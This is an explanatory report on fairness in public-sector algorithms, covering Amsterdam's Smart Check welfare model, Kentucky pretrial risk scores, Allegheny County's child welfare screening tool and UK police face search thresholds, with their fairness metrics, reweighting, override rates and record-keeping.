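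The case is unusually well documented because the city handed over the model's code and records when Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for them in January 2023. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint article with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. That year the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could use such an algorithm fairly.

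### How Smart Check screened applications

A caseworker normally reads each application and sends suspicious ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped a model could replace the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would look into fewer applications and find problems in a larger share of them.

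Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's earlier benefits, assets and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, although they knew that other features could act as proxies for them. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which in its basic form adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

logit(risk) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

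Each f is a curve that the algorithm fits to past cases, so staff can see how much, for example, an applicant's assets raised or lowered their score. If the final score was above 0.56, the application went to the enforcement department.

When the model flagged an application, one enforcement officer checked whether it really needed investigating, another investigated it, and an official from a different department made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

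### The measure the city chose

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. It reasoned that an investigation without cause harms the person investigated, so each group should carry an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that measure too closely tied to the model's efficiency.

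Lighthouse Reports published these rates for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Three of the measures put non-Dutch applicants at a disadvantage and the false discovery rate puts Dutch applicants at one, which is the usual conflict when base rates differ. The base rates follow from the table, since

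false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

They are 47% for Dutch nationals and 60% for the others. An honest non-Dutch applicant was 70% more likely than an honest Dutch one to come under suspicion, but the gap in the city's measure, the false positive share, was only 29%. It was smaller because the share's denominator also includes applicants who did have something wrong with their applications, and the non-Dutch group had more of them.

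The measure does have a practical advantage in live use, because an agency can calculate it from the flagged cases and the total number of applicants. To calculate the false positive rate, the agency would also have to find out how many of the people it never investigated had made no mistake.

### The first test and the reweighting

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

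The city also measured its own caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do. They had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others when the algorithm fitted its curves. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

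weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. A hypothetical set of 1,000 past investigations, 51% of them with the label "investigation-worthy", gives these weights:

| Past cases | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
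| Western, investigation-worthy | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

With these weights, 51% of each group counts as worth investigating, and features that stand in for nationality influence the score less. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions. After this reweighting, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch nationals.

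Reweighting works partly by moving errors between groups, and it does not make a model better at telling cases apart. Ionescu and colleagues tested it on 3,000 simulated datasets with accurate labels. When a minority group had the higher base rate, reweighting increased by 6 percentage points the share of that group's true cases that the model missed. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from this increase rather than from any improvement for the other group, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Their examples are medical, where a missed case means a patient goes without care. In welfare screening, a missed case spares someone an investigation for now, but the city may later reclaim the money and leave them in debt.

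Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the first model was more likely to flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting by nationality widened that gap. A spokesperson said the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for bias against migrants as a whole could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

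### What happened in the pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, the live pilot ran from June to August 2023. Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 applications. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. In internal tests, the model had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but in the pilot it sent more people to investigators than before and found problems in about the same share of them.

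The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account of the pilot, which it dates from April to August. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The two accounts may differ because one counts wrong flags and the other measures them as a share of all flags. If investigations rose from 100 to 130 and groundless ones from 55 to 70, there would be more wrong flags, but their share would have fallen slightly. This explanation is plausible because the platform lists a lower *proportion* of false positives among the pilot's goals, but it does not fully resolve the disagreement.

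The city could not establish from its evaluation whether the model discriminated. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination, and the council agreed in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

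### How much of the reversal could be chance

The journalists' articles do not state how many of the 1,600 applications the model flagged, and the size of the possible error depends heavily on that number. The table shows three possibilities. It assumes that there were equal numbers of men and women and that half the flags were wrong, which is close to the rate in ordinary investigations.

| Share flagged | People wrongly flagged | 95% range for women compared with men |
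|---|---|---|
| 7% (the caseworkers' usual rate) | 56 | 27% less likely to twice as likely |
| 20% | 160 | 9% less likely to 64% more likely |
| 40% | 320 | Equally likely to 49% more likely |

A gender gap of 22% would be distinguishable from chance only if the model had wrongly flagged about 315 people, or a fifth of all applicants. A model with too low a threshold could do that, but it would be a serious failure in itself. With fewer wrong flags, the pilot results are consistent with no gender gap.

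The reversal is even harder to establish, because it depends on comparing two gaps, and the first had its own margin of error. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed for most of the groups it checked, but these reversals are not independent evidence, because the groups overlap. Most people without a Western nationality also lack Dutch nationality, for instance, so a few unusual weeks could have shifted several comparisons together.

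The journalists could not settle this from individual records because European data protection law barred the city from sharing them. Instead, the journalists wrote the tests, city staff ran them, and the journalists received only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to the journalists' knowledge. The totals divide applicants in eight ways, such as by gender or by Dutch citizenship, but cannot show how migrant women fared. City staff also could not reproduce their original split between training and test data. Their new figures for the reweighted model differed from the published ones by more than rounding would explain, though the overall pattern was the same.

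### What else could explain it

If the reversal was real, the most likely cause is the training data. More than half of the past investigations were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. A model trained on such data will overstate the risk of an ordinary applicant. A score of 0.56 from a model trained on an even split would mean a risk of only about 9% where the base rate is 7%, by the Bayes' rule calculation used earlier for group B. The pilot's flags seem to have been right more often than that, presumably because the honest people in the training data had already looked suspicious to a caseworker, and ordinary honest applicants scored lower.

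This mismatch can explain why the model flagged too many people, but it does not easily explain why the bias changed direction. If reweighting had equalised the false positive shares at base rates of 47% and 60%, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have been about 31% more likely to be flagged than an honest Dutch one. In a population where both base rates were low, the city's measure would then have shown a bias against non-Dutch applicants again, but the pilot showed the opposite. For base rates alone to produce that result, more than 32% of non-Dutch applicants would have to be investigation-worthy if 10% of Dutch applicants were. Either the false positive rates changed between the test and the pilot, or the numbers were too small to support a firm conclusion.

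Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, because the ratio of wrong flags to missed cases was much higher in live use than in the tests. That ratio is weaker evidence if the city learned of missed cases only when staff happened to refer an unflagged application, because it would then have undercounted them. The rise in investigations is better evidence that the threshold was too low. A higher threshold would have reduced wrong flags in both groups but might not have closed the gap between them.

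The reweighting may also have overcorrected. The weights cancelled the link between nationality and errors among people caseworkers had chosen to investigate. If that link was weaker among applicants in general, the same weights would have made Dutch applicants' scores too high. This explains the reversal by nationality quite well, but the reversal by gender less well, because the city did not reweight by gender.

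The labels may also help explain the reversal. The city admitted that "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation, and its meaning may have changed when the checks began to have consequences. In the pilot, women and Dutch nationals were wrongly flagged more often, as the city had also found when caseworkers did the flagging. This may be a coincidence, but in both cases enforcement staff decided whether a suspicion had been justified. If they confirmed suspicions about men and migrants more readily, women and Dutch nationals would be recorded as wrongly flagged more often, whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them.

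Finally, the applicants in summer 2023 may have differed from those in 2021–22. The city could have checked by comparing the 15 features across the two periods, but the published accounts don't include such a comparison.

### Drift, or a failure to carry over from the test

Values alignment drift would mean that Smart Check started the pilot fair and became unfair, but no published figure shows that it started fair. The pilot's results are totals for the whole period, so the gap could have existed in the first week or appeared only in the last. The baseline came from a test that differed from the pilot in its applicants, in how staff assigned the labels, and in what happened after a flag. The first model's baseline also came from a different model than the one piloted. With so many differences, it is more likely that the test results did not carry over to the pilot, but the records do not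 rule out drift.

Drift and a failure to carry over to live use call for different remedies. More frequent checks catch drift, but they would only have confirmed sooner that Smart Check was unsuitable. A silent run, like the one for the London mammography system, can reveal a failure to carry over before anyone is affected. Amsterdam's test on the 2021–22 applications was close to a silent run, but it used applications more than a year older than those in the pilot.

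To tell the explanations apart, the city would have needed several kinds of record:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Counts of flags and wrong flags for each group, week by week | Whether the gap was there from the start |
| Scores from both versions of the model for the same applications | What the reweighting did |
| The 15 features in each period | Whether the applicants had changed |
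| A check, without consequences, of a random sample of unflagged applications | Missed cases and the false positive rate |
| Caseworkers' decisions on a random share of applications, made without seeing the score | Whether the model or something else caused the gap |

Weekly counts from a three-month pilot would be very small, so the first record would have had to cover a longer period. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment system in live use, drew on five years of decisions, enough to examine how disparities developed over time. Scoring the pilot's applications with the old model would also give only part of the answer, because nobody investigated most of the people whom only the old model would have flagged.

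The caseworkers' own screening decisions would probably have been the most useful record, but the way the city ran the pilot left it without them. The article carried by the Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports' methodology, which is more specific, says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, making comparison impossible. According to the Algorithm Register, a human did check the flagged cases, but only after the model had scored them, so the check could not show whom a caseworker would have picked without the score.

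If caseworkers had kept screening a random half of the applications, the city could have compared them with Smart Check on similar people over the same weeks. If women had been worse off under both methods, the cause would probably have been something about the applicants or the investigators' judgements, whereas if they had been worse off only under Smart Check, the cause would have been the model. The earlier figures for caseworkers could not be used for this comparison because they came from different applicants in a different year.

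Amsterdam has since gone back to screening by caseworkers alone. The city's own analysis had found their screening to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by the time the journalists published in June 2025.

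## Bail in Kentucky and child protection in Allegheny County: when the users change

Amsterdam could not tell whether its model or its staff had caused the bias, because it had no record of what caseworkers would have decided without the model. The evidence from courts in the US state of Kentucky is clearer. The courts used the same checklist to score arrested people from March 2011 to June 2013, and during that period a new law changed how judges were supposed to use the scores. Bail decisions changed at once, more for white defendants than for Black ones, but over the following years judges gradually moved back towards their old habits.

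### Kentucky's score and the 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The 2011 checklist had 12 yes-or-no questions and a maximum of 24 points. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high.

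Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer phoned a judge, described the person and the alleged offence, and gave the risk level but not the points. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant would have to pay to be released.

House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, required judges to consider the risk level and made release without money bail the default for anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason, but a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough, as Albright (2024) explains in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

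The default was far more lenient than judges' existing practice. About 90% of cases were at low or moderate risk, yet judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that a default in line with existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14. The checklist gives no basis for choosing between the two thresholds. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, so a judge who overrode the default was disagreeing with that policy at least as much as with the risk prediction.

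### A rise in releases that faded

Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, evaluated the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. She used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a change with the trend after it. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect.

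The effect on how many people left jail was much smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the default every time. Presumably many of the people now released without paying would previously have paid to get out. The change benefited them but did little to reduce the number of people in jail.

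By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the rise in release without bail had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Within a couple of years of the law, the overall release rate had fallen below its level before the law.

Some of the fade may have other causes. Kentucky replaced the checklist with a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in July 2013, so the later years reflect changes in both judges' habits and the scores. The same law also affected arrests, and therefore the mix of people who came before a judge. An interrupted time series cannot separate these influences. Still, the wide differences between judges make it hard to believe that the tool was the main cause. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and so overrode the default about two-thirds of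 the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70%, and others almost never did.

Virginia had a similar experience with a score meant to steer low-risk, nonviolent offenders away from prison and jail. After the state adopted it in 2002, the share of eligible offenders who avoided prison or jail, or got a shorter jail term, went from 34% to 33%. In New Jersey, by contrast, jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk score. Stevenson and Doleac point out that New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, and that two governors in a row had championed reform, while Kentucky's judges face elections. This may explain the different results, but New Jersey changed much else about bail at the same time, so the explanation is reasonable but unproven.

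### Why a recommendation matters even if the score is old news

Albright isolated the effect of the default by comparing defendants it covered with defendants it did not:

effect = change in no-money bail at low and moderate risk − change at high risk

Anything that made judges more lenient towards everyone in the summer of 2011 would appear in both changes and cancel out. By this measure, no-money bail rose by about half for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

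But the law also made judges consider risk levels that some of them had been ignoring, so this estimate mixes the effect of the default with the effect of hearing the level. In a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) separates the two by comparing defendants just below and just above the cut-offs between levels. Between 5 and 6 points, the label changes from low to moderate but the default stays the same. Before the law, the share of defendants who got no-money bail was 7.9 percentage points lower just above this cut-off than just below it. Afterwards the gap was 9.9 points, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Between 13 and 14 points, both the label and the default change, and the gap grew from 6.5 to 12.7 points. After allowing for judges who had newly started to use the levels, Albright puts the default's own effect near that cut-off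 at 4.6 to 6.2 points. Since only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got no-money bail, that is an increase of 30% to 40%.

Albright argues that the default gave judges some protection from blame. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. Once the legislature has recommended release, it shares the blame when a release goes wrong. The results for people charged with misdemeanours who scored zero support this explanation. Their low risk was already obvious, so judges learned nothing from the label, yet no-money bail for them rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

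If judges complied because they had political cover, their compliance could decline as the law got older or after a release made the news. Albright's data end in June 2013, too early to test this.

### How the same default helped white defendants more

Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk got no-money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to get it. In the 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimates that the default raised no-money bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The 95% range for the difference between these two increases runs from about 1 to 15 points, so its direction is more certain than its size. Among high-risk defendants, whom the default did not cover, there was no consistent racial gap before or after the law.

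Most of the gap arose because judges responded differently to the law. When Albright's analysis let the law's effect vary by judge, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants had responded less. Albright suggests that the default gives judges less protection from blame in racially mixed places, but the pattern is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural, so city judges may have responded less for other reasons.

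A hypothetical state with two courts shows how this works. Neither court treats Black and white defendants differently.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Override rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| North court | 9,000 | 1,000 | 40% |
| South court | 1,000 | 1,000 | 70% |
| Statewide override rate | 43% | 55% | |

If both courts began with an override rate of 40%, the racial gap at launch was zero. It grew to 12 points when judges in the South court returned to their old habits, even though the score had not changed and no judge treated similar people differently because of race.

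Stevenson found the same geographical pattern, but no effect on racial disparities in detention once she had accounted for regional trends. Her conclusion differs from Albright's mostly because they disagree about what to count. Comparing people within the same court is the right way to test whether individual judges became more biased. A state that wants to know who benefited from its law should count the whole racial gap, because a Black defendant in a court that ignores the default stays in jail whatever the reason. There may also have been some bias within courts. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier research in which judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

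The differences between courts persisted. In 2018, 17% of defendants in Boyd County were released without financial conditions, compared with 65% in neighbouring Lawrence County, according to *Justice on a Budget*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal. Kentucky has also tried automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences, without a judge's decision. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that this programme cut the hours they spent in detention by 43%, far more than one would expect from advice that judges can ignore. It also raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points, while the increase in rearrests, 0.7 percentage points, was too small to distinguish from chance.

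### Allegheny County's family screening score

Kentucky's legislature wanted judges to follow the system's advice, but the judges ignored it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a technical fault produced advice that staff would have been wrong to follow.

When someone phones Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which starts an investigation, or screen it out. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped with this decision. It uses county records of earlier welfare contacts, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. One model predicts whether officials will remove the child from home after an investigation, and another predicts whether someone will call about the child again. The county trained both on reports from April 2010 to July 2014.

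The tool ranks each prediction against others and gives it a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering a twentieth of the predictions. The worker sees only the highest score from either model for any child in the report, so a family with several children has more chances of a high number. If any child scores 18 or more on the removal model, the report becomes a "mandatory screen-in", which a worker can screen out only with a supervisor's approval. A 19 from the other model does not trigger this rule, so two families with the same number on the screen can face different procedures.

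Some time after launch, the county discovered that live database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the information. As a result, workers had seen wrong scores, though these were usually close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and used the fault as a natural experiment. If workers had simply followed the displayed score, reports with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whatever their correct scores were.

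Child protection workers in Allegheny County changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were paying attention to it, but they were less likely to follow a score that was wrong. This held even when overriding the score required a supervisor's approval. The workers had the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves, so they could sense that a score did not fit without knowing about the fault in the tool.

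"Wrong" here means different from the recalculated score, which is only a prediction. A few of the differences arose because records changed after the call, for example when the county identified a different adult as the suspected perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes had little effect on the scores. The result shows that workers brought in useful information of their own, but not that their overrides protected more children.

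It is also encouraging because people often do worse. Researchers distinguish automation bias (following a system despite signs that it is wrong) from algorithm aversion (ignoring a system after seeing it make mistakes). Time pressure and complicated tasks make automation bias more likely, and seeing the same mistake repeatedly makes aversion more likely. Staff could therefore distrust a tool long after engineers had fixed the fault. In Maryland, where clerical errors sometimes produced the wrong sentencing recommendation, judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

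### Did the workers narrow the racial gap?

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared screening decisions before and after staff had the tool, and found no significant change in racial disparities. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared four years of workers' decisions with those the score alone would have produced. They found that the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children would have been 20% under the score alone, but was 9% under the workers' decisions. Both findings can be true because the studies used different baselines.

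Critics took the second finding as evidence that the score was biased against Black families. When the Associated Press reported the research in 2022, county officials called it hypothetical and said that staff could always override the tool. The first point is fair, since the county never meant the score to decide by itself, and any such comparison needs an invented rule for turning scores into decisions. But the second point means that the tool's fairness depends on staff continuing to override it. They might do so less often if their workloads grew or the rule about supervisors' approval became stricter, and the gap could then widen towards 20% even if the model stayed the same.

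### What an agency has to log

Checking the score alone would not reveal either change, even with a yearly check like the one US law requires for the federal prison risk score. To detect such changes, an agency needs the override rate, which is the share of the tool's recommendations that officials don't follow. It should count harsher and more lenient overrides separately. Where the tool makes no firm recommendation, as with most of Allegheny's scores, the nearest equivalent is the share of cases at each score that staff send for investigation.

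| Record for each case | What it would have helped to show |
|---|---|
| The score as displayed, and the inputs behind it | Which reports Allegheny's fault had affected |
| Whether the official consulted the score | How many Kentucky judges used the levels before the law, which Albright had to estimate |
| The recommendation in force that day | That Kentucky's default had changed while its checklist had not |
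| The final decision | Whether compliance was fading |
| Any override, its direction and the stated reason | Whether officials were correcting errors or rejecting the policy |
| The office, the official and the person's group | Whether a racial gap arose within courts or between them |

The stated reason is probably the least reliable of these. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings cited scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased other pressures on them, such as heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. If a log accepts "flight risk" as a full explanation, most entries will give no more detail than that.

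Figures for individual officials can also rest on too few decisions to be useful. Of the 433 Kentucky judges in Albright's data, only 114 made at least 50 bail decisions both before and after the law, although those 114 handled 97.5% of the cases. Monthly figures by court would be steadier and would still have shown the gap between Boyd and Lawrence.

An agency can't tell from a rising override rate alone whether to repair the tool or retrain the staff. In Allegheny, more overrides of wrong scores were a sign that the process was working, while in Kentucky, overrides of the default kept people in jail whom the legislature wanted released. Agencies often can't use case outcomes to check whether an override was right, because the override itself affects the outcome. If a judge keeps a low-risk defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Where courts assign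 cases to judges more or less at random, analysts can partly solve this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, since the lenient ones release some of the people whom the strict ones would have held.

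## Police face search in the United Kingdom: how a changed threshold changed the bias

Police chiefs in the UK changed the threshold that decides which scores an officer sees, whereas in Kentucky and Allegheny County the people using a score changed how closely they followed it. In September 2024 the chiefs learned that their national face search tool produced wrong matches far more often for some groups than for others. They raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the disparity, but restored the old one the next month because forces were getting fewer possible suspects. Two years later, forces were still waiting for a replacement algorithm.

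### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain. Officers can search these images for a match to a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from CCTV or a doorbell camera. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live cameras that scan passers-by. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the tool, forces run about 25,000 searches a month, using an algorithm from the company Cognitec.

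The officer's picture is called the probe image. The algorithm compares it with the custody images, gives each pair a similarity score, and lists the highest-scoring faces above the threshold. A trained operator looks through these candidates and passes any that seems to match to an investigator, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting.

If the person in the probe image has no custody image, the only correct search result is an empty list. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return any candidates. Lowering the threshold adds candidates, which raises this rate by an amount that depends on how high the wrong faces score. If an algorithm is worse at telling Black women apart, it will tend to give pairs of different Black women higher scores, so more of them will pass any given threshold. The person at risk is the lookalike whose custody image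 appears on the list, who is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the probe image.

### What the laboratory found

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's national measurement institute, to test the algorithm. In the test, reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, posed for custody-style photographs, phone and camera pictures, and selfies. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, split evenly between Asian, Black and white people and between women and men. The right person was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914.

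With no threshold, the algorithm put the right face first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns a face, so the laboratory also tested five threshold settings.

| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right person listed, if in the database** | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| **False positive identification rate** | | | | | |
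| Everyone | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Women | 0% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 18.7% | 41.7% |
| Men | 0% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 23.2% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| White | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
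| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false matches, so there was no gap between groups. At 0.70, almost three-quarters of the searches for Black women who were not in the database returned someone else. White men had about the same false-match rate at 0.70 as Black women had at 0.80, so a single threshold is in effect a much looser test for Black women than for white men. The rate also varied with age, and at 0.80 it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

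News reports often said that false matches were about 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, based on rates of 9.9% and 0.1% at the 0.80 setting. The rate for white women has an equally large standard error and probably comes from a single false match, so the true ratio could be very different. But the gap between white people and the other two groups is far too large to be chance.

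A high threshold also affects groups unequally. At 0.90, the algorithm listed the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. A missed match may benefit a suspect, but police also use the tool to identify missing and dead people.

An NEC algorithm for live cameras behaved similarly when the laboratory tested it in 2023. False matches rose at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, and significantly more of them involved Black people, Computer Weekly reported. The Metropolitan Police's live cameras used a threshold of 0.6 in 2024–25, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

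### Why the live rates are unknown

The volunteers' photographs were sharp and well framed, unlike a typical CCTV still. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that on surveillance images, accuracy is much lower and the effect of bias is larger.

The real database is also about 100 times bigger than the test database, so each probe image has more chances of matching a lookalike. Its demographic mix is different too. If it mirrored the arrest figures for 2020 to 2022 that the laboratory cites, it would hold about six times as many images of Black women as the test database did, and more than 400 times as many of white men. False matches would then be more common for everyone at a given threshold, but the ratio between the groups would probably be smaller.

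The laboratory estimated what would happen if the people police searched for matched those arrest figures, though it kept its evenly balanced database. In that estimate, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the wrong faces at the top of the list. White men made up 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the wrong faces.

The Home Office and the police chiefs have refused to say which threshold they use. The *Summary* helps narrow it down, because it gives the chance of listing the right person at the operational setting as over 99%. In the laboratory's table, the chance is that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the share of searches with false matches ranges from 2.7% to a third or more.

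### The higher threshold and its reversal

Officials had some warning before 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office tested an updated version of the algorithm in 2022. The new version returned seven times as many correct matches as its predecessor, but it gave more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied by race. The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's test in winter 2023, alongside work to increase the number of searches significantly.

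Police chiefs heard the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. Its documents, which Wilding and Boffey saw, record that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and sex, and that the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed the decision the following month.

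Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. The public still did not know about it when the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. During 2025 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face search and to run a search before closing an investigation, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported. The inspectorate probably did not know of the test results, since it gave this advice without a caveat.

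The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had heard about the bias only the week before. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. According to Quinn, the ICO also asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity".

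### Were the lost leads worth having?

Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the database, said the council had reverted to the old threshold "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm", in a statement carried by DESIblitz. Police had reissued their training and guidance, and Blakeman was confident that these safeguards protected people from the bias. The decision has a reasonable argument behind it, since a name on a list is only a lead, which an operator and an investigator both check. Discarding a wrong candidate may take minutes, while missing the right one may leave a rapist unidentified. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

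Critics responded that police had kept using a tool at a setting they knew was unfair. Liberty, a civil rights group, called this "deeply troubling" and asked how many people the police had wrongly identified. Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The lack of reported wrongful arrests is not very reassuring either, because nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

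Much depends on how many of the lost results had shown the right person, and nobody has published that number. The selection-rate formula from the earlier example gives a rough range, if p is now the share of probe images whose subject is in the database and sensitivity is how often the algorithm then lists that person.

Suppose the higher threshold worked as 0.90 did in the laboratory, with a sensitivity of 92% and no false matches. If 14% of searches had a result, p must have been about 15%. At the old threshold, around 41 of the 56 results in every 100 searches would have shown only wrong people, and the higher threshold would have removed them while losing about one real match.

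But in a blurred still, the right person may often score well below 0.90. At the other extreme, if none of the results at the old threshold had been false, the change would have lost police 42 real matches in every 100 searches. The true number is presumably somewhere in between. Police could narrow the range by taking solved cases in which other evidence, such as DNA, had established who was in the picture, and running the probe images at both thresholds. They could then weigh the real matches lost at the higher threshold against the false matches it prevented.

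The case for the old threshold also depends on the people who check the candidates. Researchers told the UK Parliament that operators make the final decision about identity from the list the software gives them. Call workers in Allegheny County could check a score against the caller's account and the family's records, but a face search operator has only two photographs, which the algorithm matched because they look alike.

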